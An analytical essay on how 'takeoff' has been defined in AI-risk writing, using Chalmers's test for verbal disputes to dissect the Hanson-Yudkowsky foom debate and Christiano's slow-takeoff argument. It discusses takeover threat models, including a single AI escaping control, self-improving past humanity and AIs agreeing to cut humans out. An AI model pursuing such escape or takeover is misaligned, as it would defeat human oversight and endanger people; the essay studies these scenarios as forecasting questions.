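# Verbal and real disagreement over hard and soft AI takeoff

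## What "takeoff" has meant, and how to tell a verbal dispute from a real one

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly today's abilities, or roughly human ones, to AI that is far more capable. The term is used mostly in writing about AI risk, where people have argued since 2008 about whether takeoff will be hard or soft, fast or slow. Takeoff is separate from timelines, which concern how soon powerful AI arrives. Someone can expect powerful AI in two years and a slow takeoff afterwards, or expect no powerful AI for fifty years and then a takeoff within days.

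The speed matters because it determines how long people have to respond. If AI takes thirty years to go from matching a competent engineer to outthinking all of humanity, governments can pass laws, and researchers can test each generation of systems before they build the next. If it takes three days, people will have only the safeguards already in place when it starts. Those who expect something like three days do so mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of making better AI, which then does that work better. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, I. J. Good called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion". The phrase has since reached the business news. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reported in September that some of the field's pioneers think the world is not ready for an intelligence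 explosion.

People who argue about takeoff have often meant different things by the word. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected about a dozen meanings because, when he asked people to pin down "slow" or "fast", they would "end up saying something quite different" from what he had taken them to mean. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still had to list six events that people may have in mind when they say how much time is left, from AI taking over AI research to the death of every human.

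### The definitions

The oldest relevant meaning of "takeoff" is hard takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world's ability to control it, usually by improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains the mechanism with an analogy to bonds. A constant investment yields a total that grows linearly, y = mt, but reinvesting the returns makes growth proportional to the total, dy/dt = my, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own thinking creates this kind of feedback at several levels at once. Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either peter out or go "FOOM", because growth at a pace people can follow would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns.

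Commenters on that post were already using the term differently from its author. One wrote that hard takeoff meant foom without warning, and that people might get years or decades of notice if an AI had to be able to rewrite an AI textbook before it could foom. Another pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't distinguish fast takeoff from slow.

Predicting a soft takeoff only means denying a hard one. The *AI takeoff* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this argument, describes a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local, where "local" means that a single project far outpaces everyone else. Someone can deny a hard takeoff by rejecting any one of these three features. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, rejected the local part, though he thought AI could make the economy double in months. So someone who predicts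 a soft takeoff has not said how long it will last.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary and classified takeoffs by how long they last. He measured the time from when a machine reaches roughly human level to strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly beyond that of all present humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories leave out takeoffs that last weeks. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on the book, also describes Bostrom's model of the pace. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. Past a point he called the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort. Bostrom concluded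 that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, without ruling out a slow one.

The start and end points of this clock-time definition are hard to pin down, though it looks like the simplest of the definitions. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, calls both "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for the human-level starting point) "very slippery" in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it, which starts the clock earlier and makes the takeoff look longer. A report on takeoff speeds from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures a different period, from when AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate 100 percent. Bostrom's clock starts at about that 100 percent point,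 so two people could quote "takeoff times" from these two works and be describing periods that do not overlap.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the outside world. She suggests asking how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, will happen in each calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' thinking. Even in the view she labels "slow", the world becomes unrecognizable within years of science being automated. A transition of that length is moderate in Bostrom's categories.

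Other definitions are based on the shape of the progress curve rather than how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is continuous if progress roughly matches what one would have expected from past trends. Barnett reached this definition by inverting an idea from the researcher Katja Grace, who defines a discontinuity as a jump above the past trend on a stated measure and sizes it by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. AISafety.info notes that a continuous takeoff can still become extremely fast if the trend was already heading that way. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends heavily on which past trend one extrapolates, since someone who projected the growth of the 1700s through the 1800s would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

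The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most quantitative definition in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano wanted to capture how abruptly the world moves into rapid growth. Even his slow takeoff is much faster than ordinary growth, since an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes more than 23 years to double.

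By this definition, even the Industrial Revolution was slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by another doubling over a period up to four times as long. It found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on very sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The definition also allows for the view that output will never double within a year, which Barnett calls "no takeoff".

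*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a short post from a 2019 summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that takeoff should be measured by how much work on alignment (getting AI to do what people want) humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by calendar time. Suppose the first human-level AI consists of simulated people who run very fast and keep their human values. Superintelligence might then arrive within days, but humanity, including the simulated people, would do an enormous amount of thinking in that time and might stay in control throughout. The post suggests a couple of rough proxies for alignment work, such as the number of AI safety papers published in the interval, but acknowledges that nobody has a good measure yet.

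A commenter under the post objected that nobody knows how much alignment work would be enough, and that the amount people can do in a month changes a great deal in a crisis, as wartime production in the 1940s showed. Someone who knows neither figure will just ask for more calendar time, which returns the discussion to where it started. This seems right as an objection about measurement, but the example of the simulated people still shows that a short takeoff and a helpless humanity are two different predictions. Barnett's catalogue records a related proposal from Tobias Baumann to track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for, and to measure its rise in "economic" or "political" time, which adjust for how quickly the economy or society is changing.

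Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarized the catalogue in a comment on it, writing that the definitions vary along three main axes. The first is locality, meaning whether a single project far outpaces the world or many share the advance. The second is clock time, as in Bostrom. The third is the trend of world output. If output keeps growing at a steady percentage, there is no takeoff on this axis, even if somebody builds a superintelligence. If the doubling time shrinks smoothly, takeoff is slow or continuous, and if the trend breaks abruptly, it is discontinuous or hard.

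A position on one axis does not determine a position on the others, but people's views do cluster, because a mechanism such as recursive self-improvement would push toward the fast end of several axes at once. This clustering explains why "hard" and "soft" were adequate labels for so long, and why they fail when someone holds a mixed view.

### One future, several verdicts

In one hypothetical future, world output grows by 5 percent in Year 1, and the growth rate then doubles every two years, to 10 percent in Year 3, 20 percent in Year 5, and so on. Dozens of firms in many countries build AI of similar quality, and none gets more than a few weeks ahead. In Year 5 their systems could do a fifth of all cognitive work. In Year 10 they match a typical professional at most of it. A few weaknesses remain until Year 15, when output is doubling about every four months. Then the firms fix the last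 of them, and four days later the systems count as strongly superintelligent, because they already far surpassed people at everything else.

| Definition | Verdict on this future |
|---|---|
| Hard or soft | Soft |
| Bostrom's clock, started in Year 10 | Moderate (five years) |
| Bostrom's clock, started in Year 15 | Fast (four days) |
| Open Philanthropy's clock | Ten years |
| Output doubling | Slow |
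| Continuous, judged by the trend since Year 1 | Yes |
| Continuous, judged by growth of 3 percent a year | No |

The output-doubling verdict follows because output grows by a factor of about two and a half over Years 4 to 7 and does not double within any single year until Year 10. The two verdicts on continuity differ because Year 11's growth of 160 percent is exactly what the previous ten years would suggest, but it also equals about 32 years of growth at the old rate of 3 percent. The verdict on useful safety work depends on whether people can trust the AI systems to do it, which the scenario does not specify.

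So this future is slow by Christiano's definition, fast by Bostrom's if we use the later starting point, and contains no foom. Many writers use "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" for the same event, as the editor's introduction to Naam (2026) does in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, so they would have no word for this future. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes the reverse case, in which AI improves gradually but makes up too little of the economy to show in the output figures until it is nearly transformative. Output then jumps, which makes the takeoff "fast" by Christiano's definition.

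### Chalmers's test

Two people who looked at that table and argued over whether the takeoff was fast might be having a verbal dispute, which is one that disappears when the parties say what they mean without the contested word. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once someone distinguishes these two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

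People are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, so Chalmers offers a method that does not ask them to define it:

1. Bar the contested word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, and which forms part of the original quarrel. It counts as part if reasonable parties who came to agree on that sentence, either way, would then agree on the original claim as well.
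3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly real. If there is none, it was verbal.

Chalmers contrasts an argument over whether Pluto is a planet with one over whether a man is a murderer. Without the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left to dispute in the first argument. In the second, people can still disagree about what the man did with a knife. The sentence to look for in step 2 is close to what people who debate AI risk call a crux, which is a claim that would change someone's mind about the main question if they changed their mind about the claim.

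To apply the method to takeoff, we bar the words "takeoff", "fast", "slow", "hard", "soft" and "foom". Suppose one forecaster says takeoff will be fast and another says it will be slow, but both expect the invented future above. If we ask them when output will first double within a year, how far ahead the leading firm will get, and how many days will pass between the last fix and superintelligence, they give the same answers, so their dispute was verbal. Suppose a third forecaster also says "fast", but expects one laboratory to escape everyone's control in Year 6 while the economy still grows at 28 percent. This forecaster's dispute with the "slow" one is real, because even without the barred words they disagree about who will be in charge in Year 7.

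Both pairs used the same two sentences, "takeoff will be fast" and "takeoff will be slow", but one pair's dispute was verbal and the other's was real. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties and on what else they agree about, so nobody can tell from the sentences alone. Many disputes are mixed, with the parties disagreeing about both the meaning of the word and the facts. Agreement can also be merely verbal, as when two people both say "slow" but have different futures in mind.

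Chalmers has a variant for arguments about what a thing is, which he calls the subscript gambit. You replace the disputed term with two new ones, one for each side's definition, and ask whether the parties disagree about either. For takeoff, the new terms might be slow-by-the-clock and slow-by-output. Someone may still insist that only one of them is *really* slow takeoff. Chalmers's reply is that this is now a question about how people have used the term, which could be studied through the history of the forums, and that the answer has no bearing on the future of AI.

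Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb, and it has limits. The replacement sentence may contain another contested word, which then has to be replaced too. This happens constantly with takeoff. The natural substitute for "fast" is "only days from human-level AI to superintelligence", but in the invented future, the date of "human-level" AI varied by five years depending on who was judging. The method also fails in rare cases where a word is so basic that the question can't be stated without it. Chalmers thinks some moral words may be like that. "Takeoff" plainly is not, since many people have managed to replace it.

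People who share a definition can still disagree. Two people can both accept Christiano's wording, do the arithmetic in the same way, and still differ over whether the four-year doubling will come first. Barring the word still helps, since each of them then has to say what they expect to see along the way, but it won't settle the dispute. People are also too quick to call a dispute merely verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later paper on the subject, holds that this charge carries a heavy burden of proof when made against philosophers, because they choose their words with care and the charge accuses them of a pointless debate. Some of the people who disagree about takeoff have done so for years and have written out their definitions at length, so the same burden should apply to anyone who calls their dispute verbal.

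Some disputes over words are worth having. In Chalmers's examples from law and politics, whether an act counts as "murder" or "torture" may be a verbal question at one level, but the answer still changes what happens to people. The same is true to a lesser degree of "slow takeoff", because listeners act on it. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that the phrase has come to mean a smooth takeoff, which may well be faster in calendar time. Its author long took the phrase to mean a takeoff that lasts longer, and policymakers who are new to the subject will probably make the same mistake. An official who hears "slow" and plans for decades has a false belief about the world, even if the experts who used the word agree with one another about everything that will happen. The post's author prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

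## Hanson and Yudkowsky: a "slow" takeoff that doubles the economy in months

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for about a month on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, over whether a single AI could suddenly take over the world. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later collected the posts in the e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Dai and Crowley, in a wiki entry of the same name, add that the two debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

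Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected fast change, though readers of their debate can easily conclude that Hanson expected slow change. He forecast that the world economy would double every few weeks. When the e-book of the debate appeared, the economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson on Econlib (2013), writing that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come in a "gradual and decentralized manner". Hanson had argued at length that it would be decentralized, but "gradual" fits his forecast poorly.

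### One system against the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which picks a set of tools that are good for improving one another and develops them in secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

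Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to be a fair comparison. Better tools helped the engineers but didn't change their brains. He said the same of all human history, in which science builds on science while the human brain stays the same. Recursive self-improvement would remove that limit. He also thought intelligence could go far above the human level, since neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors and evolution put the brain together haphazardly.

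In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky describes the hard takeoff he feared most. Programmers who only partly understand what they are doing build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, figures out how intelligence works, and then rapidly becomes superintelligent.

Hanson's *Setting the Stage* quantified his disagreement with Yudkowsky. They seemed to agree that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. But these estimates cover several claims together: that there is one such AI, that it rises quickly, and that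 nobody sees it coming.

### Hanson's fast economy

Hanson had published his own forecast that June, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The forecast rests on estimates of how quickly the human population, and later world output, doubled in each era. During roughly two million years of foraging, for example, the population grew from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people, doubling about every quarter of a million years.

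| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era (forecast) | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The last row assumes that the next jump will be about as large as the previous two. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so the published range is slightly faster than this assumption implies, but the difference doesn't affect the debate.) If the change followed the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. If it followed the pattern of the farming revolution, the change would be even more abrupt.

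Hanson then asked what could cause such a jump. Most inventions improve only a small part of the economy, so they barely affect its growth rate. Replacing human labor could have a much larger effect, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. He thought the most likely replacement was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An emulation, or "em", of an engineer is no cleverer than the original, but a firm can copy it far faster than anyone can raise and train a person. The cost of computing also falls much faster than the economy grows.

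Hanson had modeled this in an earlier paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". According to Yudkowsky's summary in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), people in the model can turn capital into skilled labor just by buying computers, and output then doubles on a scale of months. This happens even if the machines never become smarter than people.

Yudkowsky objected that this estimate ignored what the next big invention would be. He thought the economy might double every seven years if the invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but that a month would be far too slow if it were a self-improving AI. It made no sense to him to predict the same doubling time for both. Hanson replied that he had made the estimate without assuming any particular invention, and that different inventions might well bring different rates. He also put the chance that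 the historical pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Even that may be too low, because the pattern rests on two jumps, one of them known only from rough guesses about prehistoric populations.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Hanson's forecast is hard to classify this way because no single em outthinks humanity. If the whole em economy counts as the superintelligence, it probably reaches that level within a few years, which makes the takeoff moderate. If only a single mind counts, Hanson gives no date for when one would reach that level.

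Hanson's scenario is close to the border between slow and fast takeoff under Christiano's output-doubling definition. Suppose output grows by 5 percent in the last normal year, then by 10, 25 and 50 percent, and then doubles in a year. Output grows by a factor of about 2.2 over the four years before that doubling, so takeoff is slow. If growth in the last three of those years is instead 8, 15 and 40 percent, the factor is only about 1.8, and takeoff is fast. Hanson's description fits either path. Even the first path fails Christiano's companion condition, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A jump as abrupt as the one to farming would very likely be fast, since AI Impacts found one of its two exceptions in the historical record at roughly the beginning of agriculture.

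### Barring the words

Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to running Chalmers's test on themselves. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky described Hanson's future as much like the present except that the economy doubles far more often. He first gave the doubling time as six months, a figure he had taken from the growth paper. Hanson, the supposed advocate of slow change, replied that he had guessed a week to a month, which is several times faster, and Yudkowsky changed the text.

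Hanson, in turn, overstated the speed Yudkowsky expected. He described Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, which Hanson reckoned as growth by a factor of 10²⁰. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right. He had in mind some number of years to bring an AI to the critical point, then a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could build things molecule by molecule, and further gains after that. The next day, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his core argument did not depend on a foom happening within a week and would still hold if it took two years.

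Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over speed becomes much smaller when it is described without the words "hard", "soft", "fast", "slow" and "foom". Both expected machines to match human minds and the world to become unrecognizable within a few years of that. It would be hard to tell from their dates and doubling times alone which of them expected the "slow" takeoff.

Some of the disagreement remains. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's growth rate for a single system far exceeded anything in history, and that the mathematics behind it left out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky doubted that growth would settle into a steady exponential at all. But when they discussed the two-year foom, they cared about who would be able to respond. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a *local*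 foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was "hardly unheard-of".

Yudkowsky noticed early on that the disagreement was about locality. In mid-November Hanson posted *Friendliness Factors*, a list of reasons why the best firm in a race might finish far ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky commented that he should have called it "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Three weeks later, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson also called locality "the real sticking point". In between, their use of the word "foom" made the disagreement harder to see. Hanson titled his post about a worldwide economy of ems *Emulations Go Foom*, and Yudkowsky described Hanson's picture of many trading AIs as a "collective FOOM", so both used the word for something that Hanson believed in.

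The disagreement over locality is real by Chalmers's test, because it remains when the barred words are removed. "One project will go from minor to stronger than everyone else combined" uses none of those words, and Hanson gave a very similar sentence a probability of less than 1 percent.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's fullest later statement of his view, partly merges the two questions again. It compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fission. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. That pace was manageable, and it depended on a small share of the neutrons arriving late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately,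 had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky then describes three futures. With k below 1, smarter machines barely help to build still smarter ones, and life goes on much as before. With k slightly above 1, the world economy gradually speeds up, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. With k well above 1, one AI rewrites itself and soon has its own molecular factories. However, k only measures how strongly progress feeds on itself, and Yudkowsky allows that it could apply to a global population of AIs as well as to one. His list omits a coherent future in which thousands of competing firms share a high k, though he warns that his three cases combine several potentially independent questions into a single scale.

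### Would a lead last?

In Hanson's em scenario, the leading project could hardly be much more than a year ahead. News of the first sane em would bring enormous investment to rival projects, and they could copy what worked because there are few ways to emulate a brain. The leader would also want to start selling early, despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be so large. Hanson allowed that one country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

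Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, thought Hanson's view was far too relaxed. He argued that a government could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, which would start out with the same aims and so form a cartel more united than any in history. Hanson answered that firms would choose to scan people who were sane and could earn a lot, and that ideologues tend to split into factions. Neither had much evidence about how copied people would behave.

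Yudkowsky had a more technical reason to expect a single winner among AIs that programmers write from scratch. He doubted that such AIs could trade what they learn. If two of them saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, and their thoughts would effectively be in different languages even if they ran the same code. Differences in design would make trading knowledge harder, and improvements to an AI's code would be even harder to transfer. AIs that understood each other well enough to adapt such improvements would already be able to do AI research, and by then, he thought, the runaway growth should have started. He therefore expected each system's gains to compound within that system instead of spreading to others.

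Hanson answers in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies always look this incompatible at first. Inventors tried steam cars and pneumatic mail before most people settled on the designs that now seem obvious. Academic AI researchers neglected compatibility because they were more interested in writing papers, while commercial developers had good reason to adopt common standards. Those who did could share improvements, and loners who started from scratch would rarely beat them.

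Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this because they disagreed about what an AI mostly consists of. Hanson called a system's small modular features its "content" and its most important, least modular features its "architecture". If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. To pull ahead, a team would need a long run of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought that was nowhere near enough, and he had seen no sign in AI research of even that many insights. Yudkowsky held that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly deep insights.

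Part of this disagreement was also verbal. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby is an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson said that a baby also has a lot of genetically encoded information. He explained that by "info" he meant anything that helps a mind focus its attention well, such as built-in expectations about which patterns matter. Yudkowsky counted much of that as architecture, and replied that Hanson's description was much like his own picture of an AI, only with more built in at the start. Apart from the vocabulary, they still disagreed about how many separate things somebody has to discover or collect before a machine can think as well as a person, and about whether a small group could do it alone.

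The evidence on each side had a gap. Yudkowsky pointed to the brain's many flaws, and Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to build a car. The flaws show that improvements exist, but not that anyone can find many of them quickly. Hanson pointed to Engelbart and to economic history, but no inventor in that history could rebuild his own brain, so it doesn't show what would happen if one could.

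Even if Hanson and Yudkowsky had agreed on locality, they would still have disagreed about what happens to people. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs won't outpace one another than that AIs as a group won't outpace humans. He thought that once AIs had outpaced humans, they could easily agree among themselves to cut humans out. Hanson thought the AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep peace among themselves, and would not risk those institutions by exterminating anyone. This disagreement is also real, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves or how many projects share the lead.

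### What they said afterwards

Yudkowsky has since claimed that events bore him out better than Hanson. He has even said, citing the Go program AlphaGo among other things, that events turned out further from Hanson's view than his own view was. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. This counts against Hanson's guess that ems would come first. It weakens his case against a runaway leader much less, because he had made that case for hand-coded AI as well.

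Neither man's forecast about content and architecture looks very good. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he liked Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered mostly by hand. Language models learn from raw text, which is much closer to what he called fantasy than to Cyc. But that text is a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's claim that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". The builders of language models succeeded more or less by running neural networks on huge computers, which Yudkowsky had listed among the ways people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence.

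As for locality, rival laboratories now build their language models on similar architectures, which fits Hanson's prediction of common standards better than Yudkowsky's prediction of incompatible designs. But Yudkowsky's main claim is about what happens after an AI can do AI research for itself, so this doesn't refute him. He had allowed that human researchers might bring AI fairly smoothly to average human ability, though he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree".

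Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post and again in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, more than a decade after the debate. In the conversation, he said it is better to wait until most problems appear in substantial form before working on them, because people who save their resources have more to work with later. The case for working on AI risk early therefore depends on arguments that AI is an exception. But in December 2008 he had told Yudkowsky that somebody should be planning for a single all-powerful AI even if the chances were small. He said he objected only to so many people overrating those chances that other problems got too little attention.

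## Christiano's "slow takeoff" and the claim that slower means sooner

Paul Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog in February 2018, and most people who have argued about "slow takeoff" since then have had to address what he meant by it. He described the old dispute as one between people who expected advanced AI to come as a breakthrough within a small group and people who expected a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. He took the second side and considered Robin Hanson a central example of it. He also argued, counterintuitively, that AI will affect the world more, and sooner, if takeoff is slow than if it is fast.

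### The argument of the essay

The basic argument has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have nearly the same impact, including on economic growth and its owners' military power. So by the time anybody builds the incredibly intelligent AI, its weaker predecessors should already have transformed the world.

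Christiano described a fast takeoff as one in which annual growth in world output goes from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without spending time near 30 percent. Output doubles in a little over two and a half years at 30 percent growth, and in about ten weeks at 3,000 percent. Christiano instead thought AI would raise growth to something like 50 percent a year before a stronger AI raised it to 100 percent, and that the gap between the two would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

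Christiano thought slow takeoff meant larger effects sooner. He believed that the two sides disagreed mostly about the time before superintelligence, and much less about what happens after it. In the fast story, weaker systems may matter, but far less than AGI, so somebody builds AGI in a world that still looks roughly like 2018 and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In Christiano's story, somebody builds AGI in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". At any moment before superintelligence, AI has therefore had larger effects in the slow story than in the fast one.

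Christiano thought this difference should change people's plans. In a slow takeoff it becomes obvious well in advance that AI will transform the world, so researchers can try different approaches to safety and policymakers have time to react. He warned that this would still happen within a few years, so people could easily fail to cope unless they prepared.

An argument about investment gives the first premise some support. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it, because the investors would have made enormous profits in the meantime. One reader restated the argument in terms of trade-offs, and Christiano accepted the summary. Developers want their systems to be as useful as possible, but they have to trade some qualities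 against others, such as generality against speed. The range of combinations they can achieve probably grows gradually, so the best available system should not suddenly become much better in every respect.

Christiano thought the history of technology mostly fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees are almost useless at technology. If AI works the same way, a project could triple its computing power, make a few adjustments and get a vastly more capable AI.

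Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for things other than scientific ability, and that the human talent for technology was close to a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make every system useful, including those at the chimpanzee stage. Such a system would be nothing like a chimpanzee, and he thought it would almost certainly have been enough to dominate the world of 2018.

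A reader then asked about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far better at making technology than the average person even though his brain was about the same size. Christiano said his answer still applied but was a bit weaker, since evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. He also compared the spread of human running speeds with the history of the land speed record, and said the numbers seemed to undermine his point.

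Christiano didn't find some of the other reasons for expecting a fast takeoff plausible, such as the idea that AGI depends on a secret ingredient, or that understanding tends to click into place all at once. To others he replied that an intermediate stage would come first. He expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before one that is great at it, and an AI that takes firms a moderate amount of time to deploy before one they can deploy almost instantly. He also argued that by the time machines replace the last humans in a process, those humans will be adding only a little to its output, so replacing them won't cause a sudden jump in output.

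These answers make an intermediate stage likely, but they don't show that it will last for years, which Christiano's conclusion requires. Yudkowsky aimed much of his later criticism at this gap.

### Sooner than what?

Whether "slower means sooner" is true depends on what we hold fixed when we compare a slow takeoff with a fast one. Suppose that in a slow takeoff, world output grows by 3 percent in 2030 and the growth rate doubles every year until it reaches about 3,000 percent in 2040, when superintelligence arrives. The table compares this with two fast takeoffs. One reaches superintelligence in the same year as the slow takeoff, and in the other, output starts to grow faster than usual in the same year as in the slow takeoff.

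| Year | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff, same end | Fast takeoff, same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2031 | 6% | 3% | 3,000% |
| 2033 | 24% | 3% | 3,000% |
| 2035 | 96% | 3% | 3,000% |
| 2037 | 384% | 3% | 3,000% |
| 2039 | 1,536% | 3% | 3,000% |
| 2040 | about 3,000% | 3,000% | 3,000% |

(For simplicity, growth stays at 3,000 percent once superintelligence exists.)

If the end is fixed at 2040, Christiano is right, because the slow curve is higher in every year between 2030 and 2040. By the end of 2035, the slow world produces more than four times as much as in 2030, and people there have been living with AI's effects for years. The fast world produces only 16 percent more than in 2030, and people there have barely noticed AI's effects.

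If both takeoffs start in 2030, the fast curve is higher from 2031 until the slow one catches up in 2040. Large effects come earlier in the fast world, and superintelligence arrives nine years earlier.

The two fast takeoffs have the same shape but happen nine years apart. Which of them to compare with the slow takeoff depends on timelines, not on how abrupt takeoff is. "Slower means sooner" therefore combines a claim about takeoff with the assumption that superintelligence arrives on the same date either way.

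Yudkowsky objected to this assumption in a September 2021 chat about the essay, calling Christiano's phrasing "disingenuous". He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have its large effects *later* from now, even if those effects come earlier relative to superintelligence. He argued that any estimate of when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on beliefs about how thinking ability scales, so changing your mind about takeoff must also change that estimate. In the graph he considered correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and reaches its own peak later. This closely matches the right-hand column of the table, where the fast takeoff peaks in 2031 and the slow one has only just begun.

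This works as an objection to the word "sooner". Someone who switches from one view to the other will probably change their predicted dates as well. If a single insight could turn a modest AI into a superintelligence, somebody might have it next year, but nobody will get there next year if it takes a whole industry a decade of steady improvement. Christiano himself expected both a smoother takeoff and a longer wait than many of the people he was arguing with.

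But the objection doesn't affect the order of events, which Christiano's advice about planning depends on. If weaker AI transforms the world before AGI exists, people will build AGI in a transformed world, whether in 2030 or 2060. Yudkowsky accepted that the slow view implies this order, but he didn't believe things would happen that way. He also rejected the fast curve as a picture of his own view, because he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until AI killed everyone within seconds.

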